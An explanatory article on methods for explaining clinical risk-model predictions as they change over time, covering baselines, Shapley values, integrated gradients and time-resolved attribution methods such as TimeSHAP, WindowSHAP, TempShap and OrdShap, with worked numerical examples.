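# Explaining clinical model predictions as they change over time

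## How clinical models produce and explain a prediction

A clinical prediction model takes recorded facts about a patient and returns a number, usually the probability of some event within a stated time. The event might be death in hospital, a heart attack in the next ten years, or sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Older models are simple enough to work out by hand. A nurse adds up points for pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and a few other signs, and anyone can see which signs made the total high. Models fitted by computer to thousands of hospital records can often predict earlier and more accurately, but they combine their inputs in ways nobody can follow by reading the formula, so researchers have built separate methods to explain their predictions. These methods have to cover different things depending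 on the model's inputs and how often it predicts.

### What models read and when they predict

In the simplest case, staff compute a severity score once, at admission or after the first day, as with the long-established intensive-care scores APACHE and SAPS. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that also makes a single prediction. It uses routine vital signs from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital.

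A monitoring model repeatedly recalculates a patient's risk during care. One example is Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, which its developers describe in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. It pulls data from the electronic health record every hour and estimates the chance that the patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. Many monitoring models use only a recent stretch of the record, called the lookback window. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) define this formally in *DeltaSHAP*. At time step T, the model uses the last W steps of every measurement, and at the next step the window slides forward by one. The input changes at every step, even if nobody has measured anything new, because the oldest step drops out.

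Other models use years of a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays, in the order in which they happened. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) trained on many such histories to forecast which diseases a person will develop. A model like this can make a prediction at any point in the record. The review cautions that many studies described as longitudinal still test the model at one fixed horizon, so a good result may show only that the model summarises past data well and reveal little about how the disease develops.

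Survival models estimate how long a patient will remain free of an event, so they give a probability for each future date. Clinics use them for conditions that progress slowly, where a doctor sees the patient every few months. A joint model, the best-known version for repeated visits, fits the path of a marker over time together with the way the risk of the event depends on that path. In type 2 diabetes, the marker could be HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months. Each visit adds a value, which shifts the estimated path and the forecast for the years ahead.

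### Attributions and what they are measured against

Most explanations of these models are attributions, numbers that measure how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. The change is measured from a baseline, a reference input that stands for a patient about whom nothing notable is known. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to how people blame a cause by imagining the case without it. For pictures, the usual baseline is a black image, which the model gives a score near zero, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines the baseline in these terms.

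Clinical data has no obvious neutral baseline like the black image used for image models, because even a pulse of zero is informative. The baseline might be the average patient, a healthy person, or the same patient yesterday, and the choice can change the explanation completely. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that, for a linear model with independent inputs, an input's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.2 points for every extra heartbeat per minute, and the patient's pulse is 100. Against a population average of 80, pulse adds 4 points. Against the patient's own pulse of 110 yesterday, it subtracts 2 points. Both figures are correct because they measure the pulse against different baselines.

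Attributions are complete if they add up exactly to the difference between the prediction for the patient and the prediction for the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy", and Kim and colleagues call it "efficiency". Completeness is a useful but weak check, because a method that assigned the whole difference to one randomly chosen input would also pass.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. The paper concerns language software, but the distinction applies equally to clinical models. Suppose the explanation for a sepsis alert names a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Clinicians would find this plausible, but if the model had actually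 relied on the hour when the blood was drawn, the explanation would be unfaithful and nobody at the bedside could tell. A faithful explanation can also look absurd because the model has learned something absurd. Even a faithful explanation does not show what is making the patient ill. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from August 2026, notes that attribution methods in sepsis can summarise the direction and relative influence of lactate or blood pressure but do not establish causes.

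### Shapley values

The most common way to compute attributions comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players wins together. In a clinical model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings.

A hypothetical model has two inputs, breathing rate and lactate, and predicts a 10% risk when both are at their baseline values. Changing only the breathing rate to the patient's high value raises the prediction to 20%. Changing only lactate to the patient's high value raises it to 14%, and changing both raises it to 40%. The increase of 30 percentage points has to be divided between the two inputs, but their separate effects, 10 and 4 points, account for only 14 of it. The other 16 points appear only when both inputs are abnormal, so the amount each input adds depends on which is changed first.

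| Order of adding the inputs | Breathing rate adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate, then lactate | 10 points | 20 points |
| Lactate, then breathing rate | 26 points | 4 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 18 points | 12 points |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders. The attributions of 18 and 12 sum to 30, as completeness requires, and the method has split the joint effect evenly, 8 points to each input. With more inputs the general formula is

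$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where F is the set of all inputs and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S carry the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

Lundberg and Lee brought this idea together with several existing explanation methods under the name SHAP. They proved that, for a given way of representing absent inputs, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: completeness, no credit for an absent input, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's attribution does not fall.

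That proof depends heavily on how absent inputs are handled. Few models accept a patient with no creatinine value, so SHAP averages the output over the values that the missing input might take, and the baseline prediction becomes the average prediction over the data. To keep the computation manageable, programs usually draw those values as if the inputs were independent, but clinical inputs are not. For example, laboratories calculate the estimated filtration rate of the kidneys from creatinine, so a program that varies one while holding the other fixed will create patients who cannot exist. These out-of-distribution inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Some deployed systems do not score real patients whose data are this unfamiliar. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar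 and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model in two San Diego emergency departments that flags a case as indeterminate when the data are too unlike its training examples. An explanation method that runs a model on invented patients has no such safeguard unless somebody adds one.

Computing these values exactly is also difficult because forty inputs have about a trillion possible subsets. In practice, programs sample a limited number of orders or use Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating them by weighted linear regression.

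### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, gradients provide an explanation with less computation. The gradient of a model with respect to an input measures the model's sensitivity to that input, which is how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. The gradient at the patient's own values fails as an explanation wherever the model's output has levelled off. A predicted risk that has already reached its ceiling does not respond to a small change in lactate, even if lactate raised it to that level.

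Sundararajan and colleagues solved this by adding up the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the patient x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. Their smallest example has one input. The output equals the input up to 1, then stays at 1. The baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 2. The curve is flat at 2, so the plain gradient gives the input no credit, even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. Along the path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output.

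A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check that the attributions sum to the expected total and to use more steps if they do not. The method needs access to the model's gradients, whereas Shapley values need only its outputs.

The two methods can disagree on the same model and the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the patient's values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the patient's values. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", so a hospital that picks either method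 is choosing a convention for dividing credit. Their paper also argued that integrated gradients holds a unique position among methods of its kind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and they offer new proofs from other sets of assumptions.

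### Why clinical records are hard to explain

Both methods assume a tidy list of inputs. Two public intensive-care datasets, which researchers often use to test explanations of monitoring models, show how far hospital records are from that. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, released records of 38,597 adult patients who passed through critical care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. PhysioNet 2019, which Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) describe in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, was a public competition to predict sepsis hour by hour from 40 variables, with 40,336 patient records open for download. (Some of those records come from the same Boston hospital, so a method that succeeds on both datasets has not quite succeeded in two separate places.)

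In the PhysioNet data, nurses and monitors update most vital signs every hour, while most laboratory values arrive about once a day. In an hourly table, the laboratory columns are therefore mostly blank. The model needs a number in every cell, and a common remedy is forward-filling, which replaces a missing measurement with the last recorded value. The model then treats yesterday evening's lactate as this morning's, so an attribution to "lactate, 9 a.m." may refer to blood drawn the evening before.

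Gaps between measurements do more harm for some tests than for others. Pahud de Mortanges, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating explainable artificial intelligence for multimodal and longitudinal data in medical imaging*, contrast prostate-specific antigen, which changes slowly enough that one can guess the values between two tests, with C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. A patient could have two normal C-reactive protein results some months apart, both under 3 mg/L, and between them a severe pancreatitis with an unrecorded peak of 280 mg/L.

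The gaps are also informative, because clinicians order tests when they are worried. The inputs to Sepsis Watch include antibiotic doses and lactate measurements, and its developers acknowledge in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that suspicion of sepsis may have prompted both. They also found that telling the model whether a test took place in a given hour, apart from its result, improved its predictions. Such a model can raise a patient's risk because somebody ordered a lactate, even if the result is normal. A faithful explanation would then show clinicians their own suspicion as though it were a finding about the patient. Testing habits also differ between hospitals, and Reyna and colleagues report that algorithms that had learned one hospital's data-collection behaviour tended to do worse at a hospital that had supplied no training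 data.

### A snapshot explanation at the bedside

A snapshot explanation explains one prediction at one moment, without referring to any earlier prediction or model version. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical example. Its neural network takes in up to 24 hours of data on six vital signs and 27 laboratory tests. A second component uses deep Taylor decomposition to pass the predicted risk backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs.

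For one patient, the model returned a sepsis risk of 76.2%. The display lists the ten most relevant measurements, led by fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin (a blood protein). Each measurement has a row with a dot for every reading. The dot's colour marks unusually high or low values, and its size shows the attribution, which is how much the reading contributed to the prediction. The dots for breathing and pulse grow towards the moment of prediction although the readings barely rise, which suggests that the network gives recent values more weight. A plain ranked list would not show this change over time.

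Lauritsen and colleagues built and tested the system on past records from 163,050 hospital admissions in Denmark. They discussed the model with emergency clinicians while developing it, but left to later work how well clinical experts understand its explanations compared with the alternatives.

A monitoring model can produce a new snapshot explanation at every update. The sepsis model in *Development and validation of a machine learning model* runs every hour inside a hospital's record system, and its developers use SHAP to interpret individual predictions. Each explanation covers one prediction without reference to earlier ones. Lauritsen and colleagues note that staff respond either to a high score or to an increase in the score. A snapshot explanation accounts only for the high score.

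## Choosing which question the explanation must answer

A prediction change is the difference between a model's outputs for the same patient at two times, such as a rise or fall in predicted risk. Explaining the change takes a different calculation from explaining a single score, and usually a different display. The people who build or buy a monitoring model have to decide what clinicians want to know from it before choosing a calculation or display.

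### The case against a single snapshot

The same risk score can describe a patient who is improving or one who is deteriorating. Kim and colleagues give the example of a 40% sepsis risk, which is an improvement if the previous reading was 70% and a serious deterioration if it was 10%. Suppose the average patient's risk is 8%. A complete snapshot explanation measured against that average divides up 32 points in both cases, although one patient's risk has just fallen by 30 points and the other's has risen by 30. The two lists of attributions may well differ because the patients' records differ, but neither list shows whether the risk is rising or falling.

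During recovery, a snapshot can mislead. Kim, Mun and colleagues, in *Delta-XAI*, describe a risk that climbs from 10% to 90% and then drops to 70%. At the third reading a clinician wants to know what is getting better, but existing methods often still highlight the features behind the earlier decline. Completeness explains why. With a baseline risk of 10%, a prediction of 70% leaves 60 points to account for, and the inputs that keep the risk high will fill the list. Some invented attributions show the effect:

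| Input | Attribution at 90% | Attribution at 70% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +46 | +30 | −16 |
| Blood pressure | +24 | +22 | −2 |
| Breathing rate | +10 | +8 | −2 |
| Total above the 10% baseline | +80 | +60 | −20 |

The snapshot at 70% lists lactate as the main reason for concern, even though lactate accounts for 16 of the 20 points of improvement. A doctor who saw only that snapshot might conclude that the treatment was failing. Subtracting the earlier list from the later one gives the right answer here, as it does for complete methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, so the problem is showing only one list.

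Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, argue that an explanation should concentrate on what is new since the clinician last saw the patient. Dozens or hundreds of events may have entered the record since then. Many of a very ill patient's results are abnormal anyway, so a list of abnormal results is little help. A heart rate that has been high for two days keeps the risk high, but it cannot explain why the risk rose this afternoon.

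In one of their cases, two methods gave different explanations for why the predicted risk of death for a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The first method scored values by how strongly they are associated with death across all patients. It picked out a temperature of 102.8°F (39.3°C), low urine output and an oxygen saturation of 100%, but the temperature had already been raised, the urine output had already been low, and the oxygen saturation had not changed. The authors suspect that 100% saturation looked dangerous because it is common in patients on ventilators. The second method, which compared values with the patient's own earlier ones, also chose urine output but added two blood pressure readings. Neither reading was alarming in itself, but the diastolic pressure had dropped from 72 to 55 and the mean pressure from 95 to 74.

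The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker than the case suggests. An intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated the results that each method chose for 40 alerts. They accepted as signs of deterioration 57% of the results chosen by the second method, 52% of those chosen by the best statistical scores and 24% of those chosen at random. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap heavily. Every method, including random choice, could choose only from results that had arrived since the assumed ward round, so the ratings cannot show how a snapshot drawn from the whole record would have fared. Kim and colleagues also start from the claim that practitioners attend mainly to changes, and then test their method on recorded data without asking practitioners.

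### Three things that can change

A patient's predicted risk can change because the patient's data have changed or because the hospital has installed a new version of the model, with different parameters or data-processing rules. The explanation a clinician wants can also change, even when the patient's data and the model stay the same. Each kind of change calls for its own comparison.

| What changes | Question | What to compare | Method family |
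|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's data | Why has this patient's risk risen or fallen? | One model version's outputs for the patient's record at two times | Attribution of the prediction change |
| The model version | Would the previous version have given this patient the same risk? | Two versions' outputs for the same record | Comparison of model versions |
| What the clinician needs to know | What would help with the decision at hand? | The clinician's present questions and the explanation on offer | Interviews and trials with users, followed by a choice of snapshot, change explanation or general facts about the model |

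The first two can happen together. If a hospital replaces its model overnight, a patient's score may be higher in the morning although nothing has happened to the patient. If the hospital has kept the old version, running it on the morning's data would reveal this. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) cites earlier studies in which practitioners wanted to know how recently a model had been trained and what its data contained. Those practitioners were asking about the tool in general, but someone looking at a score that jumped overnight needs an answer about this patient and these two versions.

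Clinicians' needs are harder to observe than data or software, partly because clinicians may not know them in advance. Sporsem, Finserås and Strümke (2025) followed a small team at a Norwegian hospital building an application to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy. Before they had used the system, the clinicians struggled to say what explanations they needed. The team made progress by starting with minimal explanations and refining them in response to the clinicians' reactions.

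Experience with a tool probably changes the questions too. Clinicians interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and wanted to know when a model might fall short, for instance because it had not used part of a patient's history. Familiar measures of accuracy mattered when they first took up a tool, but whether they kept using it depended on whether it was repeatedly right about their own patients. A doctor in the first week with a monitoring model may therefore want to know what data it uses and where it fails, and a year later may only want to know why the predicted risk for the patient in bed 12 has risen.

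### Compared with when?

Even when it concerns only changes in the patient's data, the question "why has the risk changed?" is incomplete until someone specifies the earlier time to compare against. Suppose a model estimates the risk that a woman with pneumonia will need intensive care within a day. For simplicity, the model uses only the latest value of each measurement.

| Time | Risk | Temperature | Systolic blood pressure | Breaths per minute | Lactate |
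|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:00, admission | 55% | 39.1°C | 88 | 28 | 4.2 |
| Tuesday 09:00, ward round | 18% | 37.2°C | 118 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Tuesday 15:00 | 44% | 38.6°C | 98 | 27 | 1.6 (no new test) |
| Tuesday 16:00, now | 40% | 38.6°C | 98 | 23 | 1.6 (no new test) |

Compared with an hour ago, her risk has fallen by 4 points, and slower breathing must account for the whole drop because nothing else has changed. Compared with the ward round, her risk has risen by 22 points. Her temperature is up, her blood pressure is down and she is breathing faster. Lactate contributes nothing because nobody has repeated the test. Compared with admission, her risk is 15 points lower and all four measurements have improved.

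Different people need different comparisons. A nurse who gave the patient oxygen at 15:00 wants to know whether it helped. The doctor who last saw her at 09:00, when her risk was 18%, needs to know that it has since risen by 22 points. A display that compared each hour with the one before might falsely reassure that doctor. The comparison with admission suits someone reviewing the whole stay.

Hardt and colleagues used the ward round as the comparison time. They assumed that doctors had finished their rounds 12 hours after admission, then recalculated the risk every two hours until the evening handover at 24 hours. An alert went out if the risk had grown by a factor of at least 1.5 and had reached at least 20%. Under that rule, the woman with pneumonia triggers an alert if her risk of 40% is compared with the 18% at 09:00, but not if it is compared with her risk at either of the other two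 times. The alert and its explanation therefore have to use the same earlier time, or staff may receive an alert about a rise with an explanation of a fall.

Comparing the current risk with a very recent one can miss a gradual change. If a risk climbs from 18% by 2 points every hour, it reaches 40% after 11 hours without a noticeable hourly jump. Small steps are also noisy. When Hardt and colleagues attributed each step in the risk to the result that had just arrived, they had to train the model to produce a smoother curve, and even then the raters accepted only 40% of the chosen results. A longer gap can make a real shift easier to see. Their example is a patient whose temperature was 98°F at the last doctor's visit and is now 102°F. The rise crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the model may react strongly.

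A computer rarely has data on when a particular clinician last looked at a patient. The 12 hours was assumed for convenience in an experiment. On a real ward, the surgeon, the nurse and the night doctor will have last seen the patient at different times, so a fixed comparison time will be wrong for some of them.

### Needs that change over the course of a disease

In hospital these comparisons cover hours or days, but a clinician may treat a patient with a chronic disease for years. In *It Is a Moving Process*, Corti, Oltmans and colleagues (2024) studied how the need for explanations develops over that time. They argue that earlier research treated explanations as fixed and ignored how care unfolds. They worked with 16 clinicians at a European university medical centre who treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that progressively scars the lungs. They took the clinicians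 through a patient journey map, which charts what happens to a patient from the first symptoms onwards, and investigated what information they needed along the way. They describe the content, delivery and relevance of explanations as developing over the course of care, and find that the individual patient's condition and the clinicians' own agency can influence how clinicians deal with the system.

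*Clearing the Air* (Oltmans, 2023), a master's thesis on the same disease at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, describes how to build a map of this kind. Oltmans collected patients' posts from an online forum and used software to group them by topic. Removing irrelevant groups left 81 topics, the largest about oxygen equipment. A designer then placed the topics along the hospital's own timeline of care. The finished map has eight stages, from before diagnosis, through tests, treatment planning and follow-up, to rapid decline and end-of-life decisions. It branches much more than the hospital's documents did and includes the parts of patients' lives that doctors do not see.

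The thesis used the map in 11 interviews with doctors and researchers, a smaller group than in the later paper. Participants first described how they work at the different stages. They then discussed the tedious or difficult parts of the job, followed by an imaginary AI tool that could help with them. The interviewer waited until then to ask what they would want to know about the tool, and when. Oltmans had first tried a working prototype in a group session, but it led the doctors to discuss one particular use.

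The map shows why one type of explanation would not suit every stage, although the pairings below are inferred from the course of the disease, not from the interviews. Doctors often mistake pulmonary fibrosis for heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease at first, so a useful early explanation would show how this patient differs from people with those conditions. A snapshot can do this with the right baseline. At follow-up, typically every three months, the diagnosis is settled and the team may be considering a change of drug, so the natural comparison is with the previous visit or the start of the current treatment. When the disease suddenly accelerates, the family and the doctor may have to discuss palliative care. They will want to know how this decline differs from earlier ones and how much to trust the forecast.

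Both studies come from specialist care for a single disease, and the interviews in the thesis dealt largely with imagined tools. The studies are good evidence that a designer should ask about each stage separately, but they don't show which explanation would improve a decision at any stage.

### When a snapshot is enough

If a model runs only once, on the first 24 hours of intensive care, there is no earlier prediction to compare with, so a snapshot is the only kind of explanation available. A snapshot also suits a doctor who takes over at the evening handover and has never seen the patient, because a list of what changed since 09:00 would leave out the long-standing problems that the day team already knew about.

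A summary of changes is also of little use when little has happened. Hardt and colleagues tested their explanations only on patients with at least 40 new events, because a doctor could feasibly read through fewer than that. Oltmans noted something similar in the group session in Rotterdam, where it emerged that doctors would not use an explanation if they could check the output against the patient in front of them. If a patient's condition is stable, the prediction change is close to zero, and an explanation of it may consist mostly of noise. (A steady risk does not guarantee a stable patient, though. A new fever that adds 6 points and slower breathing that removes 6 leave the total where it was.)

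Every additional explanation takes up attention. A model that runs hourly on a ward of 20 patients makes 480 predictions a day, and nobody has time to read an account of what changed in each one. The practitioners cited in *Clinicians' Voice* worried that AI tools would add to their workload and wanted more guidance on how to interpret explanations. Oltmans lists lack of time among his early findings and adds that doctors often feel no need for extra information they have always managed without.

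Hospitals already have a version of this problem, called alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because there are too many alarms. Hardt and colleagues proposed alerting on increases in risk, partly to avoid repeated alarms for patients whose risk is always high. This reduces interruptions, but a patient who arrives with a risk of 80% and stays there never triggers an alert. The doctor still needs to know why that patient's risk is 80%, even though there is no change to explain.

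## Finding which past measurements drive the current prediction

When a patient's predicted risk stays at 80%, the doctor may want to know which readings from the past two days are keeping it there. A time-resolved attribution scores each feature at each time separately, so lactate at 06:00 and lactate at 18:00 each get a score. Several methods can compute these scores, and they differ in how much computation they need, what they substitute for a reading they remove, and whether they show if a reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

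### The same lactate values in a different order

Suppose a simple model starts from a baseline risk of 10% and uses three lactate values taken six hours apart. It adds 5 percentage points for every mmol/L by which each reading exceeds 1. Patient A's lactate is rising and patient B's is falling.

| | 06:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 | Lactate as a whole | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, lactate (mmol/L) | 1 | 2 | 4 | | |
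| Patient A, attribution | 0 | +5 | +15 | +20 | 30% |
| Patient B, lactate (mmol/L) | 4 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Patient B, attribution | +15 | +5 | 0 | +20 | 30% |

An explanation that lists only the feature shows "lactate, +20" for both patients, even though A is getting worse and B may well be responding to treatment. The time-resolved attribution puts 15 of A's points on the newest reading and 15 of B's on a reading that is 12 hours old, so B's doctor can see that the score is based mainly on a lactate level the patient no longer has. It also exposes a weakness in the model, which counts an old reading as heavily as a new one.

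A better model would give more weight to recent readings. The two patients would then have different risks, and their lactate totals would also differ because complete attributions must add up to the prediction. A doctor still couldn't tell from the total whether it came from a very high reading yesterday or a moderately high one just now.

### Why nobody can compute the exact values

Forty-eight hourly readings of 30 features fill a table of 1,440 cells. If each cell is a player in the Shapley calculation, there are 2<sup>1,440</sup> subsets to try, a number with 434 digits. One more hour of data multiplies that by about a billion. Even a modest table has far too many subsets to try. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) used 24 time steps and 14 features, which gives 2<sup>336</sup> subsets.

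The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes a technique that fixes the Shapley values of some time intervals and hides the rest, so that the number of model runs no longer grows exponentially with the number of features multiplied by the number of time points. The 48-hour table would still require at least 50 billion runs, which is too many to compute in practice. Usable methods therefore have to reduce the number of players, sample a small share of the combinations, or avoid combinations altogether.

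They also need a substitute for each reading they remove, and the choice of substitute sets the baseline for the attribution.

### Merging hours into groups

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) is the oldest of the current Shapley methods for sequences. It extends Kernel SHAP to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a running summary forward. It can score a whole feature, a whole time step or one feature at one time step. Like Kernel SHAP, it gives signed scores and replaces the values it leaves out with reference values from other records.

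TimeSHAP saves computation by merging early history. It splits the sequence into a recent part and an older part and treats them as two players, which takes only four model runs to score exactly. It can then move the split until the older part contributes almost nothing, and treat that part as a single player from then on. If only the last 8 of 48 hours matter, 240 cells and one merged block remain to be scored.

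Bento and colleagues tried this on a bank's model for detecting stolen accounts. For the sequences it flagged, they could prune the history to 10% of its length, and the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. The influence of past measurements may not fade so quickly in a clinical model. Zhao and colleagues studied models that forecast weather, transformer oil temperature and exchange rates, and found that the influence of most features was nearly even across the 24 input steps. Merging early history would save little for a model like that.

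*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapted TimeSHAP for an intensive care model that predicts at every time step whether a patient will acquire bacteria resistant to several drugs. The original method explained the final prediction, and the adapted version, IT-SHAP, also explains each intermediate prediction, using only the steps up to that point.

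WindowSHAP (Nayebi et al., 2023) merges neighbouring times into windows throughout the record. With six-hour windows, the 48-hour table shrinks from 1,440 cells to 240 pairs of feature and window. If each window covers all the features at once, only eight windows need scores, and all 256 subsets can be tried. The scores then show which windows mattered, but not which features. Each extra window doubles the number of subsets. Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) ran into memory limits with WindowSHAP in *DynSurvX* and had to use a sample of the subsets.

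The analyst also has to choose where each window begins and ends. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments, including the usual equal lengths. To get a value for each time point, it divided each segment's attribution by the segment's length. A six-hour window with an attribution of +12 would then give +2 for each hour. This preserves the total, but the division makes the hourly values equal even if one bad reading at 03:00 accounts for the whole +12.

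A dynamic version of WindowSHAP avoids some of this by starting with long intervals and subdividing only those with large attributions. Nguyen and Guilloux add a screening step for models that predict survival from repeated clinic visits. They first treat each marker's entire history as a single feature, drop the markers that contribute little, and look for important periods only in the remaining markers. This reduced computing time by 41–80% compared with WindowSHAP.

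Both the screening and TimeSHAP's pruning evaluate a long stretch of data by its net attribution, so they can miss measurements whose effects cancel out. If a high reading on Monday adds 10 points to the prediction and a low one on Tuesday subtracts 10, the marker's total is zero. A program that screens on the total would discard the marker, even though both readings affected the prediction.

### Giving every cell its own value

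TempShap keeps all the cells separate. For each random order it samples, it sets every cell to that feature's average in the training data, then restores the patient's real values one at a time in that order, recording how the prediction changes at each step. For the 48-hour table, one order takes 1,441 model runs. The changes along any one order add up to the difference between the predictions for the all-average record and the complete record, so completeness holds however few orders TempShap samples.

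The program follows each random order with its reverse, which splits the joint effect of any two cells evenly, as in the earlier example with breathing rate and lactate. If cells affect a model's prediction only individually or in pairs, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. Real networks are more complicated, so Zhao and colleagues used 32 such pairs of orders to chart influence over time. For the 48-hour table, 32 pairs would take about 92,000 runs. In one of their tests, about 111,000 runs of a small recurrent network took half a second on one graphics card, but a large transformer would take far longer.

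Sampling combinations of cells works better than removing cells one at a time when several cells carry the same information, as they do after forward-filling. If one lactate result fills the next 12 hourly cells, removing any one of them may barely change the prediction because the others still hold the value. Zhao and colleagues built an artificial case with two nearly identical copies of the signal that drove the outcome. Removing one copy at a time recovered about half of their joint value, while the sampled Shapley values recovered approximately all of it.

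TempShap divides up the forecast's squared error rather than the forecast itself, so a positive number means that a reading made the forecast more accurate, whether it pushed the forecast up or down. The calculation needs the true outcome, which nobody knows at the bedside, but a hospital could use it to review closed cases, for instance to find out which readings misled a sepsis model. Zhao and colleagues did not test TempShap on patient data. To check their results, they also ran a variant that divides up the prediction itself, which would give ordinary signed attributions.

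### Separating a reading from its place in the sequence

A cell's attribution mixes the effect of a reading's value with the effect of its position in the sequence. For example, a lactate of 4 may matter because it is high or because it came last. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects by shuffling the patient's readings and hiding different subsets of them. It computes each reading's average attribution at every possible position. With d readings, this gives a d × d table whose entry γ<sub>i,ℓ</sub> is the average attribution of reading i at position ℓ.

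OrdShap reduces each row of that table to two numbers:

$$\bar\gamma_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\gamma_{i,\ell},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)(\gamma_{i,\ell}-\bar\gamma_i)}{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)^2}$$

The first is the value score, the reading's average attribution over all positions. The second is the position score, the slope of the best-fit line through the row, where ℓ̄ is the middle position. A positive slope means the reading raises the prediction more when it comes later.

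Suppose a second lactate model adds 1 point for each mmol/L above 1 in the first reading, 3 points in the second and 5 points in the third. Under this model, patient A's risk is 28% and patient B's is 16%.

| Reading | If first | If second | If third | Value score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mmol/L | +3 | +9 | +15 | +9 | +6 per place |
| 2 mmol/L | +1 | +3 | +5 | +3 | +2 per place |
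| 1 mmol/L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are the same for both patients because A and B have the same three readings, and shuffling them produces the same six sequences. To tell A from B, a reader has to combine the scores with each reading's actual position. A's reading of 4 came last, one place after the middle, so it contributes 9 + 6 = 15 points. B's came first and contributes 9 − 6 = 3. The value scores add up to 12, which is the average increase over all six sequences and matches neither A's 18 nor B's 6. Value scores alone would therefore not account for the risk on the screen. Timing makes no difference in the first lactate model, so every position score there would be zero.

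Ordinary Shapley values can completely miss an effect of order. Hill and colleagues imagine drawing three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves, where a hat is worth 3 only if it comes after the bag, and gloves are worth something only as a left-right pair. Neither the full sequence nor any subset in that order is worth anything, so every item has a Shapley value of zero. OrdShap gives the hats and the bag non-zero scores because they would be worth something in another order. A clinical model could behave the same way if it responded to low blood pressure only when it followed a certain drug.

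The clinical experiments used two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, as sequences of events such as tests, infusions and medicines. In one case the model predicted a hospital stay of less than three days, but shuffling the same events often reversed that prediction. Kernel SHAP gave a large attribution to a bedside glucose test. OrdShap attributed most of the effect to the test's late position in the sequence, which the authors consider sensible because the test is routine and normally reveals little about a patient's condition. Their interpretation of this single case is reasonable, but it does not show that the model had learned anything medically sound about timing.

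An exact calculation would need every subset of events in every order. OrdShap's faster version samples some subsets and some orders, and its computing time grows with the number of subsets times the number of orders tried for each. Shuffling events also creates improbable histories, such as an antidote given before the poisoning, and the model's response to them may mean little. Hill and colleagues offer an extension that keeps chosen runs of events together.

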